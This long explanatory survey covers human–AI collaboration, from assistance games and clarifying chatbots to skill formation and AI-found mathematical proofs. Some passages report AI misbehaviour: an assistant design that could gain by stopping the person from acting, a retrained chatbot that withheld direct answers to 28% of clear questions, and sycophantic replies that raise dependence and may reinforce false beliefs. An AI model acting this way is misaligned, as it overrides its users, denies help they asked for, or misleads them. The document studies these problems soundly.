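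In one early version, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed or removed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting so that it can do the work instead. In an assistance game, both players receive the same reward for every correct block, so the assistant gains nothing by taking over work the person would have done equally well.

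### Rewarding the whole conversation

Chatbots have a related problem because developers commonly train them with ratings of single replies, and a full answer based on a guess often looks better than a question. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a model for how the rest of the conversation was likely to go. For each possible reply, a second language model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward depended on whether the user got what she wanted, how much text she had to read and write, and how engaging another AI judged the conversation to be. Looking about two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

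One simulated user asked for a program to split a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately wrote one that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The retrained model first asked what the user needed, then wrote a program that passed every test.

In one study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: a small Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the retrained model. Compared with the original model, the retrained one increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Instructing the model to ask questions made people slower, partly because it asked unnecessary ones.

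The retrained model still had some of that fault. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but it also failed to give a direct answer to 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. The participants themselves judged the documents, and the study did not include any that the AI wrote alone. The study is evidence that people prefer a more collaborative assistant, but it doesn't show that collaboration produces better writing than the AI would by itself.

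### Asking only when the answer is worth it

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses unnecessary questions by applying assistance games directly to language models. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates asking a question, receiving each likely answer and acting on it. It asks the question if the expected improvement outweighs the user's trouble in answering. This is the calculation from the two-option example, with a language model supplying the options and their values.

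REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of a user's preferences on a test of planning household tasks. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also took account of whether the user could correct it later, and often went ahead without asking if she could do so with little effort.

More reasoning doesn't seem to make models ask for clarification automatically. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications when they had more time to think. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results for models not trained to ask. In its experiments, a person told a model which piece to place, sometimes ambiguously. All three models tested asked more often when they were less sure which piece the person meant, and nearly all their questions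 named the piece causing confusion. But the link between uncertainty and asking was weak, so the models often failed to ask when they should have.

A language model played the user in REVOIR's tests, so the lesson from Overcooked applies. Simulated users may answer questions more patiently and clearly than real ones, which would make asking seem less of a burden and more useful than it is. CollabLLM was also trained with simulated users, but its results with real people suggest that such training can carry over. But those conversations averaged only 28 minutes, and the Minecraft players were building a single small house. Agents now often take on much longer projects, during which a user may change her mind or forget what she agreed to, and a wrong guess at the start can waste hours of work.

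### Partners in thought

People want more than good questions from a colleague on a hard problem. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), Collins and colleagues propose that AI should be a "thought partner" that people can understand, that understands them, and that shares with them a picture of the world accurate enough to work from. They suggest drawing on research into how people think together to build systems that explicitly model both the person and the problem.

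A mathematician's collaborator should notice when she has misunderstood a definition and explain a proof in steps she can check. The two also need to agree on what the problem is. Assistance games mainly concern the machine's understanding of the person and do little to help the person understand the machine. That was the difficulty for the radiologists who treated an AI's opinion as independent of their own.

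Partners can share a picture of the world and still have different information. Two detectives who agree about how burglars work can help each other more if they have interviewed different witnesses.

The requirement that people understand their partner may be the hardest to meet as AI gets faster and writes more than its users have time to read. An agent that stopped to make sure its user followed each step would be a better thought partner, but it would take much longer than one that worked alone.

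## What do people and AI systems learn from each other?

People can learn a lot from a machine that outperforms them, provided they still have to do the work themselves. The longest record of this comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and during 2017 developers released other programs that played better than any person. Lee said the match made him question human creativity and realise he had to study Go more.

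Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one KataGo would have made. If the chances were 49% and 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

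Memorising the machine's moves does not seem to fully explain the players' improvement. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. Players also got better between moves 21 and 50, when a memorised opening was no longer much use because 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Their replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from the machine's preferred line.

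Professionals also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs appeared, the first new move in a game was usually poor, scoring 0.61 points below other moves. Afterward, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which almost closed the gap. To test whether the new moves came from AI, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the historical record, as if they had been played before 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

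All the professionals had access to the programs, so the study has no comparison group and cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement. Still, it is hard to think of another reason why play improved so abruptly after 66 years of little change. The grades cover only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

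Go players had to work out for themselves why the machine's moves were good. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of the reasons behind chess moves from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game only by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a list of weights, v, so that multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results shows how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for weights that satisfied

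v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

while using as few of the numbers as possible.

A list of weights may fit AlphaZero's choices without containing anything another player could learn, so the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained this student on positions where the concept was strong, then tested it on other positions of the same kind. They kept the concept only if the student got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. They also discarded concepts that human games accounted for as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

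*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, describes an experiment in which four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, tried to learn chess concepts from the AI system AlphaZero. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. With four people and no comparison group, some of the gain could have come from practice or easier puzzles, and the experiment did not test whether they won more games afterwards. But it does suggest that even the best human players can learn ideas that a machine found without human help.

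Tournament players have a strong reason to learn, because the rules forbid them to consult a program during a game. Most people who use AI at work or school, however, can consult it while they do the task.

### Students and programmers who practise with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when students lose that help. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with one of two AI tools or with neither, then sat an exam without AI. GPT Base was an ordinary chat with GPT-4. GPT Tutor used the same model with safeguards, and guided students through a problem step by step instead of giving them the answer.

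| Tool | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

This was a randomised experiment, so the lower exam scores are good evidence that GPT Base did harm. Students tended to copy its answers to get through the exercises. GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm and more than doubled practice scores, but it did not improve exam scores. Practice scores alone were therefore a poor guide to how much students learned with either tool.

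People can also learn from AI help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on algebra and statistics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no hints. Only the people given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, though the difference in learning between the two groups given hints could have been due to chance.

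Adults learning on the job face the same problem. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote two short programs using Trio, a Python library none of them knew. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, a skill people need to supervise code written by AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

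From recordings of their screens, the researchers sorted the people with AI by how they had used it. Anthropic, which published the study, gives these averages:

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked one or two questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
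| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The people who used AI to understand the work did about as well as those without it, or better, and the seven who asked only about concepts were nearly as quick as anyone. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions. The trial shows that access to the AI reduced learning on average, but not that different habits would have prevented this. The quiz also came only a few minutes after the work, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember after a year.

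The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help on request, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last round, but people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. Larger records of AI use don't solve this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that adoption data capture the use of existing skills much better than the learning of new ones. For example, a company can see that its junior programmers finish more work with AI but not know what they could do without it.

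### Do experienced doctors lose their skills?

The evidence that people lose skills by using AI is weaker than the evidence that they fail to acquire them. The best-known study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

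A fall of six percentage points matters to patients and is too large to attribute to chance. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that nobody randomised the doctors or patients, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change might explain it. Fatigue might also explain it, since Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived.

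A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimetres.

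| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but there was no measurable sign that they had learned from it once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Before that adjustment, the group's detection rate seemed to keep part of the gain afterwards. That rate was raised because the three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase.

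For the experienced doctors, the adjusted results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Every doctor also went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over those months could have hidden an effect. Deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore plausible but unproven. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and later test all of them without it.

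### What machines learn from people

Programmers used to automate a task by writing down its rules. This protected many skilled workers from automation because they could not fully explain what they did. A doctor may see at a glance that a child is sick without being able to say how she knows. Modern AI learns from examples, so it needs a record of her judgements rather than an explanation of them.

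One such record is a demonstration. A model given many examples of an expert's work can learn to predict what she would write or do next. Another is a correction, such as a lawyer's edits to an AI-drafted contract, which show what was wrong and what to write instead.

Developers also use ratings, in a method called **reinforcement learning from human feedback**. A person sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

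P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Rating is the first job this method automates, because the reward model can score millions of replies that no person reads.

Everyday collaboration can have the same result. Suppose an AI reads 80 of every 100 scans itself and passes the 20 it finds hardest to a radiologist. Her answers give it training examples for those difficult cases. If training on them lets it handle half of those scans, it will pass on only ten of every 100 in future. She can stay useful if new kinds of scan keep appearing, or if she knows things that the hospital doesn't record.

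When a hospital pays a radiologist to read a scan, it also gets a training example that it can keep after she leaves. This weakens the protection that Brynjolfsson saw in knowledge nobody could take out of an employee's head. Acemoglu and colleagues propose strengthening people's rights over their expertise to address this problem, though it would be hard to value any one correction. Such rights also give experts no bargaining power where a machine can learn without them, as AlphaZero did in chess.

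### How a small bias can grow

AI that learns from people also learns their mistakes, and can amplify them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

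The AI amplified the bias because the answers were noisy as well as biased. If the answers had nothing to do with the faces, but 53% of them were "more sad", an AI that said "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match about 50.2% of them. An AI that always said "more sad" would match 53%, so training an AI to match the answers pushes it towards always saying "more sad". When the researchers trained the AI on random answers with this slight bias, it called every set "more sad". When they trained it on accurate answers with the same bias, the bias stayed at three points.

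A new group of people then worked with the AI that had learned from the first group. They judged each set, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Before working with the AI, they had said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last round, they had picked up its bias, and 61% of the answers they gave before seeing the AI's were "more sad". The bias did not build up in this way when people took the AI's place, partly because those people had not exaggerated the bias they learned from.

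In this experiment, people picked up the AI's habits much as the Go players did. But Go programs learn from who wins, which keeps their habits sound, whereas this AI learned from people's opinions. Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgements improved when the AI was accurate. The experiment covered only one cycle, since nobody trained another AI on the second group's answers, and judging a crowd of faces in half a second is an unusual task.

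Chatbots trained on ratings could produce a similar loop, because people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* that found flattering replies were common across leading models. These replies made people trust and depend on the AI more, and made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. If users also rate these replies highly, training on the ratings will produce more of them. Dohnány and colleagues argue that in long conversations with vulnerable people, a chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases can strengthen false beliefs and, in extreme cases, contribute to psychiatric illness. They propose a mechanism but do not establish how often this happens.

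### Where will the next experts come from?

Most experts learned by doing simpler work that their seniors needed done, and AI can now do much of it. Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017 with a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of that staff's work. In the 1990s, he was a junior member of the council, writing memos, tracking data and drafting speeches. He thinks AI could do 95% of that job if senior people directed it.

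Furman thinks senior people are safe because of the work they do, not because they are cleverer. The chair spends most of the day in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, while junior staff and even some very experienced economists mostly write analysis and email it to somebody. As evidence of what AI can do, he points to a system he built that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. His 95% figure still comes from memory, not a test. He also says he would not be who he is without that first job and its mentors, and he separates whether AI could replace such staff from whether it should.

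Many former officials objected, and *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected their replies. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said the work depends on reading the room, which he doubts AI will ever do well. Furman would keep people for the meetings, so the two disagree less than it seems. Casey Mulligan, an economist in the Trump administration, said two federal offices needed more economists after he built AI tools there, because faster research increased the demand for it.

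Claudia Sahm, who worked for Furman at the council, objected that his staff went on to run economic policy at the Treasury and to found a research centre at Yale. In a later column, which the Chinese news site ifeng summarised in *“Replacing 20 Economists with AI” Sparks a Debate* (2026), she added that the council's most important task is to stop bad ideas. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate, used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo there in the 1960s opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Sahm thinks that AI seldom objects to bad ideas, and that junior staff are often the best at noticing when something is wrong because they haven't yet absorbed every doctrine of the profession. Arrow was already eminent, so he is a poor example of that last point, but his memo shows why a president needs advisers secure enough to say no.

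Sahm's point about careers is the harder one for Furman to answer, because the council produced experienced economists as well as memos, and his estimate covers only the memos. Arrow is also known for the theory of learning by doing, in which people become more productive through experience. Researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) apply it to entry-level tasks, which they call "the curriculum through which workers accumulate the human capital" they need later.

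An employer may have good reason to cut that curriculum even if the economy needs it. Suppose a trainee costs £40,000 more than an AI that would do the same work, and what she learns will later be worth £60,000 to whoever employs her, after paying her higher salary. Training her is worthwhile overall. But if there is a 50% chance that she will leave, her employer can expect only £30,000 back, so it chooses the AI. Most of the council's staff are there temporarily, so nearly all the benefit goes to somebody else. If every employer reasons this way, there will be too few experienced people in twenty years, unless AI can do the senior work by then. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, speculated in reply to Furman that AI would end up supplying the ideas as older experts retired without successors, and called this "a disaster waiting to happen".

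Sahm agrees with Furman that having junior staff mind machines all day would waste talent, but says that how to design their jobs is a choice. The experiments with students and programmers suggest having trainees attempt the work first, use AI for hints and explanations, and take regular tests without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming website Codeforces, offers some support for the tests. Ordinary users improved more slowly the more their records suggested that AI was doing their practice for them. The pattern did not appear among people linked to the teams for two elite contests that forbid AI, perhaps because the contests selected people who used AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. The finding is only a correlation, but an employer worried that AI is doing trainees' practice for them could give them a problem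 to solve without it before promoting them.

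## What is left for people once AI overtakes them in a field?

When AI overtakes people in a field, it usually takes over the search for solutions first. People may still choose the problems, check the answers and understand the results, but they can lose those roles too. The table gives one example from each of four fields.

| Example | Who chose the problem | Who found the solution | Who checked it | Who understood it |
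|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence chess with computers | Nobody, since the rules set it | Mostly the program | Mostly the program | The players, in part |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | A mathematician | Mostly Claude, with his guidance | Proof-checking programs | Nobody completely, by early December |
| Code at Anthropic, 2026 | Mostly employees | Mostly Claude | Employees, with AI | Employees, in part |
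| Medical scans in the United States | The patient's doctor | A radiologist, often with AI | The same radiologist | The radiologist |

### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess players have lived with stronger machines for longer than anyone else. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later he tried advanced chess, in which each player could consult a program during the game. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. Kasparov explained in a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, that the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Navigation software similarly removed much of the advantage London's trained taxi drivers had from knowing the streets.

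In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but the winner was ZackS, a team of two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer, and even strong players who used their machines less well.

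Accounts of how ZackS worked differ. Kasparov credited the amateurs with "coaching" their programs to look very deeply into positions. In *Smarter Than You Think* (2013), the journalist Clive Thompson described them proposing moves themselves and comparing several programs' evaluations. They sometimes picked a move that the programs rated poorly, to unsettle an opponent. In Kasparov's account, the two men mostly decided which positions the programs should examine, while in Thompson's they also contributed chess judgement. The result can't show whether their direction or their judgement mattered more, because nobody replayed the tournament with the same programs running alone. It was also a single tournament, though people still cite it as proof that a person with a machine beats a machine alone.

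That conclusion is out of date in any case, because chess programs have improved enormously since 2005. The best evidence on what people add today comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move. Its international federation allows them to use programs, and almost every game between its top players now ends in a draw. The players may still contribute something. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so a person could improve slightly on an excellent program without winning more games. But a person can add very little when the program makes so few mistakes that an opponent can exploit.

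People still want to play against and watch other people. Dommaraju Gukesh, one of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas, became world chess champion in December 2024 in a match with a prize fund of $2.5 million. A free phone app would have beaten either player, but spectators wanted to know which of the two would win, and they couldn't learn that by watching a stronger machine play.

Human chess players therefore no longer add to the strength of play, but people still watch them. Few other workers can count on an audience. A patient with a suspicious lump wants the right diagnosis, and gains little from knowing that a person struggled to find it.

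### Mathematicians as directors and checkers

Mathematics has changed much faster than chess did. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles used ChatGPT to work on a problem from 1983. Yurii Nesterov had proposed a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, but nobody had proved that it always settled on an answer. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and put them into a new prompt. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Ryu had chosen the problem, and he checked and understood the whole proof.

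Jordan Ellenberg and colleagues also saw something in an AI's output that they had not asked for. They wanted to find large values of a quantity connected with ways of shuffling cards, so they gave the task to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by trial and error. When they studied the program it wrote, they realised that it was building high-dimensional cubes. They recognised that this structure, which mathematicians had overlooked for about 50 years, was interesting.

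It can be hard to separate the human contribution from the AI's. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues used a Google model to get an elegant proof of a simple case, and the proof showed them how a more general argument should work. They sketched that argument and had the model fill in the details. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that he did not know whether the idea was the model's or theirs.

By the autumn of 2026, AI needed much less of this help. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and proved that their solutions can break down in finite time. The Next Web reported a dispute over the origins of that work with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had published related results with Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster traced the ideas behind their approach to two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.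 On 6 October, OpenAI released 377 more results. Most came from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), so people contributed little more to finding those proofs than stating the problem.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula gives 38,263 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number. It guarantees an error below about 1.1 million for a trillion.

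On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters had put the likely date at around 2035, according to a comment in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said that the problem needed something beyond current AI. He thought people and AI might make further progress on it together around 2050, as Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*.

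By Alpöge's account, he set the direction and Claude did much of the hardest work. They started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier, related problem. The method limits how many points can have some property by constructing a function that equals zero at all of them. For example, if the function is a polynomial of degree 100, there can be at most 100 such points, or at most ten if it has a tenfold zero at each. Repeated zeros therefore tighten the limit, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of them.

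Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found a promising place to try them. This led him and Claude to chains of operations called theta lifts, in which each link would do the job of one repetition of a zero. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links, or a thousand links when X is a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics in the final argument.

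This is the recollection of one participant, who works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Nobody has tested whether Claude would have found the proof without him, or with a less expert partner. In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though Anthropic reported that it found a significant related result in the process. Scientific American judged then that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Alpöge's guidance may explain why Claude had succeeded by November, but so may a better model or the ideas in OpenAI's October results, which come first in his own timeline.

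He also hadn't needed much judgement to pick the problem, because it was the most famous one in mathematics. An AI company that wants to impress people can find such problems on a list.

### How people checked 17 million lines

Alpöge published about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, but no readable paper. He announced that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and many news stories repeated that figure. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called the figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

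Mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day without reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four things they established:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
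- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The reasoning is valid. Several checking programs, including some by outside contributors in other programming languages, accepted it.

People still had the small but important job of making sure that a few lines stating the hypothesis meant what they should, and that the checking programs were sound. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used Claude Code to run his own check. Claude operated the programs, but the programs produced the verdict and anyone can rerun them, so this is less circular than it sounds. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and results and found no errors.

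On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. It was checked in a similar way. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, as McBurnett (2026) recounts in *After the heroes*. Ordinary referees would have needed far longer. In mathematics, checking is easier to automate than most other parts of the work, although people often assume it is what humans will do once AI produces the answers.

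### Why one AI proof was easier to understand

Understanding the theorem has taken longer. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who published the four criteria eight days before the announcement, said afterwards that "we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett).

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof. One edition has about 76,000 lines and another, meant for readers, has about 300,000. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, explains how the hypothesis follows from thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it leaves out one essential estimate. The Lean proof has no such gaps, but a mathematician who wanted to follow the whole argument in early December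 still had to rely on the code.

One of OpenAI's October results, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was much easier to understand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported less than two weeks after the release that experts had worked through the proof. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly x^θ for some fixed θ below 1, while the full hypothesis brings θ down to ½. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

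They had a head start because the proof used techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech had helped to develop. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites. Few people know all of that. So a proof is not beyond human understanding just because AI found it. Its length and whether anyone already knows the tools also matter.

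### Is understanding the part that people should keep?

Tao argued in August that mathematicians should care less about producing proofs and more about digesting them. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides problem-solving into five stages. Mathematicians find a proof, verify it, explain it, and get their peers to accept it through publication. Over the following years, the field works the result into its textbooks in the best form anyone can find. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and considers it the most valuable.

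Until recently, mathematicians could judge progress mainly by the problems they solved. Solving a hard problem usually meant developing a new technique, which others then learned and taught to students. AI can solve a problem without producing a technique that people learn and teach. Tao compares this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He expects proofs to pile up faster than people can explain or referee them. One database of problems already held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for.

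He is also wary of explanations that AI has polished too much. When a person writes up a proof, the difficult parts tend to show, perhaps in an apology to the reader or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. AI often explains trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly, and its smooth prose makes both look equally easy.

Tao's rule of thumb is that people should publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof incomplete if no person could explain it, even if a computer had verified it. The Riemann proof was incomplete by this standard when Alpöge released it. Alpöge seems to have seen it similarly, since he described the release as only one step and promised to learn the argument and write it up properly.

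De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and question whether such a thing should count as a proof. Proofs have traditionally been arguments that mathematicians can understand and share. They give a reader a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle she can go through the steps herself. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines, so readers have to trust the checking programs.

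The objection is right that something is lost, but "empty" is too strong. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". All of those conclusions are now established, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis holds. Mathematicians also relied on each other's word long before AI. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred people, and hardly anyone who uses the theorem has checked it all. The Lean code is better than any referee at establishing that a theorem is true, but very bad at explaining why.

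Tao's argument has a different weakness. He makes a good case that digesting proofs is valuable, but he doesn't show that people will have to do it. In the ten days after the announcement, AI helped to shorten the Riemann proof, draft guides to it and look for gaps. Tao grants that AI will get better at explaining, but expects acceptance and canonicalization to remain slow and human because a whole community has to be persuaded. That is plausible as long as people are the ones who need persuading. AI can't understand a proof on someone's behalf, but it could write the textbook they learn from and perhaps choose what goes into it.

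*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that Tao's stages begin too late, because they all concern a problem somebody has already posed. Its example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Before Turing could prove anything, he had to notice that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be a mathematical object. The proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about the ability to find new questions, because most settled questions people had asked long before. AlphaEvolve's cubes are a partial exception, but it was people who noticed the new question.

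### What young mathematicians expect

Mathematicians who took Tao's advice would still need somebody to pay them for it. Universities hire and promote people largely for proving new theorems, and explaining other people's theorems has brought much less credit. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect this to reverse. They compare mathematicians to a city that uses gold as money and receives visitors who can make gold at will. They think mathematicians will stop competing to be first and will instead win recognition for teaching and synthesis. McBurnett, who summarises their essay, notes that Etingof has been a part-time consultant for Anthropic since July, though Etingof says he held these views before then.

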